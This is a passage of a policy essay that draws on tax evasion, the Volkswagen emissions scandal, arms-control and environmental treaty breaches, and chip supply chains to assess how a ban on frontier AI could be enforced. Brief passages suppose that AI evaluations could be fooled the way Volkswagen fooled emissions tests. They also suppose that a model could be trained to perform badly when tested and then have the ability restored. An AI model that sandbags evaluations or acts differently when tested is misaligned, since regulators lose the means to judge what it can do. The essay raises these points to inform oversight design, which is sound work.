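Guyton and colleagues, who include two IRS researchers, show that examiners in the random audits missed the kinds of evasion that rich people use. The IRS also audits people it suspects, and in an average year it audited 17 per cent of the top 0.01 per cent and found $967 million in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2 per cent of its tax, whereas the random audits implied less than 0.05 per cent.

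Much of the missing money was in foreign accounts. After the US government began a crackdown on offshore evasion in 2008, tens of thousands of people came forward under programmes that spared them prosecution. In earlier random audits, auditors had checked whether 98 of these people were declaring their foreign accounts, and had flagged fewer than five. The crackdown succeeded where the audits had failed because the government took legal action against foreign banks and obtained their records.

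Private businesses whose profits count as their owners' income hid even more. When the IRS directly audited a sample of one common type, it found that about 20 per cent of net income was unreported, five times what auditors had found by examining the owners.

In random audits alone, the top 1 per cent of earners account for 11 per cent of unreported income. When Guyton and colleagues add the offshore and business income that the audits missed, the share rises to between 21 and 44 per cent, with a best guess of 33 per cent. The top 1 per cent would then be hiding about 9 per cent of their income. The range is wide because some of the tax schemes involved are legally doubtful, and because nobody has a random sample in which examiners looked for every kind of unreported income.

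Scandinavian data also suggest that the very rich evade a larger share of their taxes than other people do. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2017) matched leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank and the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca to data on the wealth of people in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. It estimated that Scandinavians evade about 3 per cent of personal taxes on average, but that the richest 0.01 per cent evade close to 30 per cent. These countries have strong tax administrations, so weak government does not explain the difference.

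Guyton and colleagues explain it by extending the deterrence model so that an offender can pay to lower the chance of detection. Suppose that lawyers and shell companies cost $1 million and cut that chance from 50 to 5 per cent. Someone facing a $100,000 penalty would save only $45,000 on average and would not bother, while someone facing a $10 million penalty would save $4.5 million. Frequent audits give the rich even more reason to hide, because they would otherwise be more likely to be caught. A large AI developer or a state is in the same position, since it might spend only a small part of its budget on concealment that would ruin a small laboratory.

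Powerful offenders also benefit when enforcement budgets shrink, because complicated cases take the most staff. Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* reports that the IRS expected to start 2,264 audits of high-income people in fiscal year 2026, down from 6,786 the year before. Total revenue can keep rising for years while evasion at the top gets worse, because a growing economy and tax deducted from wages can make up for the loss. *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell* (Cohn, 2026) reports that taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal year 2025 while enforcement declined.

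### How Volkswagen cheated

A carmaker cannot sell a model in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified that it meets emissions standards. Volkswagen cheated to get its certificates. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in certain diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Some of the affected models dated from 2009, but the EPA did not issue its notice of violation until September 2015.

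Neither the EPA's laboratory checks nor manufacturers' tests of cars already in use had revealed the problem. The concerns came from outside government, after a university team in West Virginia and a non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions on the road. According to the California Air Resources Board's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the board and the EPA then investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

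Lawsuits and fines cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, according to Carscoops' *Ten Years Later, VW's Biggest Scandal Still Isn't Over* (2025). Connor's *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (2025) reports that a German court convicted four former managers of fraud only in May 2025, when proceedings against 31 other defendants were still open. A penalty of that size would surely have deterred a company that expected to pay it. But the people responsible probably thought nobody would find the software, and when somebody did, shareholders bore most of the cost.

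An AI regulator that tests models only at a time and place the developer knows about can be deceived the way Volkswagen deceived emissions regulators. The outside researchers needed no confidential information from Volkswagen, because anyone could obtain a car and drive it. Outsiders cannot run their own tests on a model that an AI laboratory keeps for internal use.

### Where nearly everyone complies

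Compliance can reach 99 per cent when a third party reports the facts and collects the money, as with income tax on wages. Compliance in civil nuclear power is closer to what an AI regime would need. Operators of licensed plants do break safety rules, but no American company secretly runs an unlicensed commercial reactor. A power station is hard to hide because it is enormous, takes years to build, needs fuel from a handful of suppliers and earns money only by selling electricity openly.

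Nuclear plant operators need a licence before they start, so the regulator can stop them without proving harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at every operating plant and can order a shutdown, which costs the owner far more than most fines. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators also set up a body to inspect one another, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Commercial aviation has many of the same features and also handles honest errors well. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own unintended breaches to a confidential scheme run by NASA, and those who do so promptly usually escape a penalty.

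This degree of control is expensive. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) cite an estimate that the premium for nuclear-grade quality makes up 23 per cent of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 per cent of the cost of steel. They expect AI systems to take over much of the compliance paperwork, which would make strict rules on AI cheaper to follow. That would reduce the cost of reports and routine tests, but not the profit a developer loses by waiting.

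Serious breaches still happen. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a licence, resident inspectors and an owner with strong reason to fear an accident. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The operator had persuaded the regulator to let it postpone an inspection. In 2006 the operator accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

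Frontier training resembles nuclear power in these respects, but only until the model is finished and can be copied. Most AI developers also don't need a licence to start, so a regulator would usually have to act against a project already under way.

### Obeying the letter of a rule

Someone can defeat the purpose of a law without clearly breaking it. American landowners who give up the right to build on their land can deduct the land's lost value from their taxable income, as they would a gift to charity. Promoters sold this deduction as an investment, through shares in partnerships that owned land and claimed very large losses in value. According to figures cited by Guyton and colleagues, investors in 2018 claimed an average of $4.90 in deductions for every dollar they put in. At that year's top federal tax rate of 37 per cent, each dollar invested saved about $1.81 in tax. The investors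 disclosed all this to the IRS on the required form, and claimed a total of about $9 billion in deductions that year.

The IRS can challenge such schemes under anti-abuse rules, but disputes over complicated partnerships can take years, and the delay itself benefits the taxpayer. For an AI developer, delay could be decisive, because a court might rule against a training run long after it was finished.

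*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a LessWrong post, applies this experience to AI. Its author points out that a ban on "whatever could cause extinction" would take effect only after the disaster. She wants precise limits on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to replicate without human help, and strict liability for anyone who crosses them. Her model is nuclear agreements, which use measurable quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium. She fears that legislators will settle for limits on compute because these are easy to measure, and that company lawyers will then find ways around them.

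Precise limits on capability would have the same weakness. A developer could train a model to fall just short of a defined ability, or to perform badly when tested, and then restore the ability later. Tax law addresses this with a general rule against arrangements that serve only to avoid tax. An AI law could likewise combine a numerical threshold with a duty not to evade it, and let the regulator suspend a doubtful project until the dispute is settled. However, honest developers would then be less certain about what the law allows.

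### Laws that can survive a breach

Becker asked how many offences "should be permitted", since catching offenders costs money and at some point the cost exceeds the harm avoided. The Encyclopedia of Law and Economics calls the result an "optimal amount of crime". Suppose that 100 people are about to commit an offence. Preventing the first offence costs $1 million, the second $2 million, and so on up to $100 million for the last. If each offence does $20 million of harm, the state should prevent 20 and tolerate the other 80. If each does $1 billion of harm, it should prevent all 100, at a total cost of about $5 billion.

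Most laws are like the first case. The IRS estimates that one percentage point of voluntary compliance is worth about $46 billion, but a government that loses this money can borrow, raise rates or try again next year. Society can also absorb the mistakes courts make. Tax law succeeds with 85 per cent compliance overall and 99 per cent on wages, but this does not show that a rule which must never be broken can hold. With ten AI developers, 99 per cent compliance each year still leaves a 63 per cent chance of a breach within a decade, as calculated earlier.

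But incomplete compliance with tax law does not show that full compliance is impossible either, because no government has tried to collect every dollar. Guyton and colleagues cite a study in which audits of complex partnerships brought in $20 for every $1 spent, yet the IRS audits few partnerships and the number has fallen. Governments tolerate much more evasion than the cost of enforcement can explain. Audits at least produce revenue that an agency can cite when it asks for funds, while an AI regulator whose rules were perfectly obeyed would have to justify its budget with years of inspections that found nothing.

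## How states have kept and broken treaties that bind them

No police force enforces treaties, yet the American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", and that they keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. People often repeat the claim, but Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, knew of nobody who had offered evidence for it and doubted that anyone could. Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia in the same years that it invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to weigh these records against each other. The opposite claim, that states keep their word only when it suits them, is just as hard to test, because an observer can explain almost anything a state does as serving its interests.

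### High compliance with undemanding treaties

Abram and Antonia Chayes, both lawyers and former senior US officials, assumed that states tend to comply with treaties. Officials save effort by following an existing rule, and governments have usually shaped a treaty to suit themselves before they sign it. When a state falls short, the usual causes in their view are vague wording, a lack of means or the time it takes to change an industry. By 1991, only about half the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had fully reported how much of these chemicals they consumed. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help, so threats would have achieved little.

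Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it proved much less about cooperation than it seemed to. They argued that states choose treaties they will have little trouble keeping, much as a school orchestra that stops rehearsing can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed their total number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol.

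They call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them, but each is tempted to cheat by quietly raising its own. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each country need only threaten to abandon the agreement for two periods after a violation. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to abandon the agreement for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

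A halt to frontier AI development would be a very deep treaty by this measure, so the good record of shallow ones is weak evidence that states would obey it. But compliance also depends on how easily violations can be detected. From 1954, as Chayes and Chayes describe, international rules limited how much oily water tankers could discharge at sea. Nobody could watch the captains, and tighter limits brought only modest improvement. In 1978 states instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with the oil. The tanks were expensive, yet compliance came close to 100 per cent, since port authorities could easily see whether a ship had them.

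Chayes and Chayes also argued that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. A 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, but in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States protested for years and made progress on later agreements depend on resolving the dispute. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty stayed in force during the dispute, which Chayes and Chayes thought sensible because the radar did not threaten the treaty's basic bargain.

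The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, sees the same habit as a weakness, complaining that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Which view is right depends on how much a breach can change. Washington could safely argue for years over one misplaced radar because it left the balance of power roughly where it was, but the same delay would be dangerous if the breach were an AI system capable of decisive harm.

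### Pooling the evidence on treaties

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a systematic review that they and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The researchers looked for every quantitative study of the effects of a treaty among more than two countries, and found 224. They converted the results of the 82 better studies to a common scale and combined them in a meta-analysis. They then compared six policy fields and four ways of holding states to account: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules and enforcement clauses.

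Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement clauses, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice associated with better results. Treaties negotiated among more countries tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators had to weaken the text until everyone could accept it. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its entry into force, which suggests that persuasion during the negotiations matters as well as legal obligation.

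These results support Downs and colleagues, but less firmly than the title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman say that many of the treaties have either failed or not been rigorously studied. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, researchers have few non-members to compare with its members. States that already mean to comply may also be more willing to accept an enforcement clause, in which case researchers would credit the clause with compliance that would have happened anyway. A treaty would also count as effective in such a study if it changed the behaviour of 180 indifferent states but failed to change that of the one dangerous state.

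### The spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only nine have it now (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). In the 1970s, American pressure ended projects in South Korea and Taiwan that could have produced plutonium. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

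In 1993, Chayes and Chayes were somewhat reassured that the states still outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had not openly tested or acknowledged nuclear weapons. Two of those states, India and Pakistan, openly tested them in 1998.

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 but secretly violated it. During the 1980s it developed ways to enrich uranium, partly at a site IAEA inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors were checking the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and they largely missed the rest. Iraq bought equipment from companies in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were supposed to control such exports. The programme ran for about a decade and came close to producing a weapon. It was exposed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council sent inspectors with much wider powers.

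The inspectors then dismantled the programme. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency access to more places and information, but only in states that agree to the protocol.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not allow full inspections until 1992. Within months, the International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal. In a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.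 The treaty allows a member to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The inspectors therefore had good evidence of North Korea's cheating 14 years before its first test. Negotiation froze part of the programme for eight of those years, but sanctions did not end it, and the country now has several dozen warheads. In terms of the first section's formula, detection succeeded but the attempt to stop the project failed.

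The treaty's overall record is still strong. Its members without nuclear weapons have accumulated roughly 8,500 years of membership between them, and only North Korea is known to have built a bomb after joining. That is about 0.012 per cent per state per year, far below any violation rate for the domestic laws discussed earlier. But with about 185 such members, the same rate implies roughly a 20 per cent chance that another will build a bomb in any given decade. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event. Most of these states also never wanted a bomb, and the success rate is much higher among the handful that secretly pursued one, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

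### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has never had an inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and was one of three governments chosen to hold the official copies. At about the same time, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, to expand its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, which could produce anthrax by the tonne.

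In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it from outside the country. The full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in its Biopreparat network, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

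Russia, Britain and the United States, all parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, partly because it thought inspectors would miss violations and expose commercial and defence secrets. In 2021 the State Department assessed that Russia still had an offensive programme.

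The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is the closest historical match to a secret state AI project. A major power signed the ban, used civilian research as cover and employed a very large staff, yet for most of the program's life no other government could prove what it was doing. The Soviet Union never used the weapons in war, so we can learn little from the case about whether others could have survived their use.

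### Syria and the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 is much stricter. Members must declare and destroy their stocks, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check. Syria joined in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, which other countries removed and destroyed under supervision.

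Syria had not declared everything. Inspectors soon found traces of nerve agents that its declaration did not explain, and in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Joint UN-OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end their mandate. The OPCW then formed its own team to identify attackers. That team blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria kept part of its programme until President Assad fell in December 2024, 11 years after it joined the treaty. The new government let inspectors in, and the OPCW now thinks more than 100 additional sites may need checking.

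Detection worked fairly well in Syria, partly because chemical attacks leave victims and residues. The treaty also removed most of Syria's original stock. In 2023, the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria's violations did not set off a general return to chemical armament, but the other members' compliance did not protect the people of Khan Shaykhun.

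### Whales and the ozone layer

In 1946 the main whaling nations signed a convention under which a commission would set catch limits. The Soviet Union began breaking the rules in 1948, according to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet biologist Berzin. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), in *Too much is never enough*, describe a campaign of illegal whaling that lasted 30 years. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet illegal whaling*, calculated that the Soviet Union killed at least 338,336 whales in the Antarctic but reported 185,778. They estimated its illegal catch worldwide at about 180,000.

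Ivashchenko and colleagues found that Soviet officials had falsified the catch figures for 8 of the 12 whale species hunted in the North Pacific. Besides leaving whales out, the officials sometimes reported too many of one species to hide catches of another. International observers joined the factory ships in 1972, but the illegal catches continued. A single observer had to oversee work that went on day and night, and, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, a fake celebration with a bottle of vodka was often enough to distract the observer. Some Japanese observers appear to have helped falsify the records while Japan was buying whale meat from the Soviet fleet.

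The Soviet whaling fraud came out in 1993, when Alexei Yablokov, a Russian scientist and presidential adviser, described it to 1,500 colleagues at a conference. Some Soviet biologists had secretly kept the true records, which *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016) credits for most of the later corrections to Southern Hemisphere records. By 1993 several whale populations had collapsed, and the North Pacific right whale may never recover.

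The Montreal Protocol also suffered a large secret breach, but the outcome was much better. The protocol has universal membership, which is rare among treaties (Banerjee 2025, *World Ozone Day*). Its members had officially ended production of CFC-11, a refrigerant and foam-blowing gas, by 2010. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and elsewhere reported that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, so someone was making it again.

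A second group traced the source with measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. The air contained unusually high levels of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China, and weather models pointed to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Foam manufacturers there told investigators from an environmental group that they used the gas because it was cheaper. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level. The breach lasted about seven years and probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

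Companies were responsible for the emissions, and the government had good reason to stop them once the evidence was public. CFC-11 also escapes from foam into the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it, whereas a secret training run releases nothing comparable that spreads worldwide. The harm from CFC-11 is proportional to the amount emitted, so stopping late still prevented most of it.

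### One scientist and a shared norm

Some rules are not backed by a treaty. At an international summit in 2015, leading scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019. He had worked with a small team and used forged ethics documents and ordinary laboratory methods.

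A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in a public register and published the story just before He Jiankui made his announcement. Several foreign scientists already knew of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none had warned about them publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to do something similar, Russia's health ministry called it premature.

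Nearly everyone in the field respected the norm, but it still failed to stop the act it was meant to prevent. The damage was limited because the edited genes were in three children. If He Jiankui had released something that could copy itself, his prison sentence would not have changed the outcome. He resembles the optimistic actor in the unilateralist's curse, since he seems to have expected praise.

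### Whether one breach was enough

| Rule and violator | Length of the breach | How it came out | Did it defeat the rule's purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: Iraq | About 10 years | Inspections after a lost war | No, it ended before Iraq had a bomb |
| Nuclear weapons: North Korea | Suspected from 1992; left the treaty in 2003 | Inspectors' samples | Partly: North Korea has the bomb, but most members still do without |
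| Biological weapons: Soviet Union | About 17 years | Defectors | Largely: a leading power built a huge programme |
| Chemical weapons: Syria | 11 years | Traces, victims and investigators | Partly: Syria used the weapons, while other members destroyed theirs |
| Whaling limits: Soviet Union | About 30 years | A Russian official's disclosure | Yes, for several whale populations |
| Ozone-destroying gases: Chinese foam makers | About 7 years | Measurements of the air | No, emissions fell again |
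| Gene-edited babies: He Jiankui | Under 3 years | A journalist and He himself | Only for the three children |

In every case except Iraq's nuclear programme, the violator obtained what the rule was meant to deny it. These cases strongly support the premise that somebody will break the rules, and give some support to the premise that the authorities will be too late. The evidence for decisive harm is much weaker. Whaling is the only case in which one violator ruined the result for everyone, and even there it took hundreds of ship-seasons of hunting.

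None of these cases involves a technology that would let one project do irreversible harm to the whole world. Biological weapons come closest, and that violation stayed secret for most of two decades. People who think a single AI system could be decisive can therefore accept the whole table and still expect a worse outcome with AI. Those who think AI harms build up gradually will find the ozone case more relevant.

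### Breaches nobody has found

The table also leaves out any breach that remains secret. In 1993, Chayes and Chayes wrote that members of the whaling convention had "complied fully with the quotas", and cited it as a treaty that was obeyed but failed because its limits were too generous. Yablokov revealed the Soviet fraud the same year. As late as 2016, researchers reported that Japanese whalers had also falsified data between 1960 and 1975 (Yirka, *Study suggests Japan falsified catch lengths of sperm whales*, 2016).

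Those discoveries came four or five decades after the cheating began. The Soviet weapons programme took almost two decades to expose, and Iraq's took one. If such delays are typical, the compliance record of any recent treaty looks better than it is, because much of the cheating is still undiscovered. Exposing the known cases also took a lot of luck, which a regulatory regime for AI could not plan on. Iraq lost a war, the Soviet Union collapsed, and Iraq's biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

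Other biases in the record make treaties look less effective than they are. Historians write about dramatic violations more than about the states that quietly comply, and nobody records the weapons programmes that leaders never started because they expected inspectors to find them. A count of known violations therefore does not measure how often states cheat or how much a treaty deters them.

### Why rivals refuse to be inspected

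The compliance record also omits treaties that nobody signed. Rivals could save enormous sums by agreeing to arm less, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspection reveals too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove that it was complying by allowing inspections.

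In a simplified version of the model, a secret weapons project costs 1 unit per period, has a 10 per cent chance of success and yields a gain of 50 if it succeeds. The cheater then expects to gain 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. If the other side discovers the project or sees the finished weapon, the cheater loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 10. If monitoring has a chance *t* of catching an unfinished project, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*). Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *t* reaches about 33 per cent. If the weapon is worth 100 instead of 50, *t* has to reach about 89 per cent.

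Now suppose that any inspection that catches more than 60 per cent of projects would also reveal enough to tempt the inspecting side to attack. Then the two sides can agree to ban the less valuable weapon, but no level of inspection works for the more valuable one. These numbers are invented, but the relationship between them is the core of the theory. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this security problem, the two sides could always find an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat.

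The paper tests the theory on three periods. After 1991, Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that both hid its weapons and guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

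Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown its allies and enemies how few supplies it had, which its naval minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The size of ships was harder to check than their number. Downs and colleagues cite evidence that Japan cheated systematically on the size of its ships and that the United States missed most of the violations. Two American aircraft carriers also exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by almost 3,000 tons each.

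During the Cold War, satellites made it possible to count missile silos, and an agreement to limit them followed. Mobile missiles were harder to see. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors instead stood outside only one missile factory on each side. A sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

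Coe and Vaynman note that the three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other disputes also kept these rivals apart, so the security problem may not explain all of that spending. But their documents show officials on several sides refusing inspections for the reason the theory predicts. Vaynman adds in *Enemies in Agreement*, reviewed by New Books Network (2026), that domestic political upheaval can sometimes make an agreement between enemies possible.

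AI would be hard to inspect by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. Limits need closer inspection if the restricted activity resembles civilian work, and inspection is more dangerous if other secrets are kept in the same place. A data centre might serve hospitals, train a frontier model and do military work on the same day. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that limiting such technology is also difficult because states do not want to give up its valuable civilian uses.

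Counting very large data centres would be more like counting battleships, but checking what the chips inside are computing is more like inspecting an aircraft factory, and an inspector with that access might be able to steal the model. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft agreement risks leaking sensitive information. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose devices that would work like the missile sensor, confirming whether a developer had followed the rules without exposing its models, data or code. They say that many of the technologies still have to be built or properly tested.

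### Exemptions for great powers

Powerful states can weaken a treaty's demands on them before they sign it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers because they had tested a bomb before 1967. It obliges them to negotiate disarmament in good faith but sets no deadline, and more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons. The same five hold vetoes in the Security Council. A state that suspects a breach of the biological weapons ban can complain to the Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action against itself.

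Some states write exemptions from treaties into their own laws. The chemical weapons ban lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but a 1998 US law allows the president to refuse one on national security grounds. No member has demanded such an inspection. Powerful states can also secure exemptions for their partners. In 2008, at US urging, the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to supply India with civilian nuclear technology, although India had built its weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

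States can also leave treaties. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three East–West arms treaties that states have abandoned, including one on intermediate-range missiles, and notes that Russia suspended the transparency measures of a fourth, New START, in 2023. The United States' withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. North Korea used its legal right to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but faced sanctions and isolation as a result, on a scale that no great power has faced.

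Treaties often depend on these privileges, because the strongest states would not join without them. They were tolerable in the nuclear weapons treaty because its main purpose was to stop the number of nuclear states from growing. An agreement to prevent superintelligence could not make the same concession, because the United States and China are the states most able to build it. MIRI's draft binds both, but if one of them cheated, it could veto action by the council, and the other would have to rely on its own power.

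## What it takes to build a capable system outside the rules

To build a forbidden system, an actor that ignores the rules still needs chips, electricity, skilled people, training methods and data, or else a copy of an already trained model. The chance of success (*b* in the first section) is close to 1 for some actors and close to zero for others, depending mostly on how many chips they can get and how advanced the system has to be.

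Electricity gives regulators some control over large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at roughly 10 megawatts. At that rate, a thousand chips draw about 1 megawatt, and 16 draw about as much as two electric cars charging at home. A grid operator can refuse to connect a 10-megawatt site but would not notice a 16-chip one.

Data is much harder to restrict. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In 2024 the company Hugging Face published about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text, which anyone can download. Data may still run short for the most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists data and energy among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030. But someone who wants to match an older model needs no more data than its developer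 had.

Most training methods are public, and DeepSeek described in detail how it trained its V3 model. Leading companies keep their newest methods secret, but employees who change jobs can take that knowledge with them. People who can run a large training project are scarce, which could seriously hamper a criminal group. A state can recruit from its own universities and companies, and AI coding tools reduce the number of engineers it needs.

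Customs officers can't stop a method or a dataset at a border, so most proposals for control start with the chips.

### A supply chain with few makers

Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, the dominant manufacturer, then prints billions of transistors onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet machines that only ASML makes. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for this memory. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the processor and memory side by side, a step TSMC also dominates.

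*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If tracking of new chips failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. This option would become less reliable as dangerous systems needed fewer or simpler chips, since a violator could then use a smaller factory.

China has tried harder than anyone to do without this supply chain. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output has the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's equivalent of about 23 million.

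SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it makes them with older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have machines comparable to the extreme-ultraviolet ones until after 2030. Memory is an even tighter limit for now. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much usable memory as China made that year would raise its output to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

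These figures already account for leaks. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI believes Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both.

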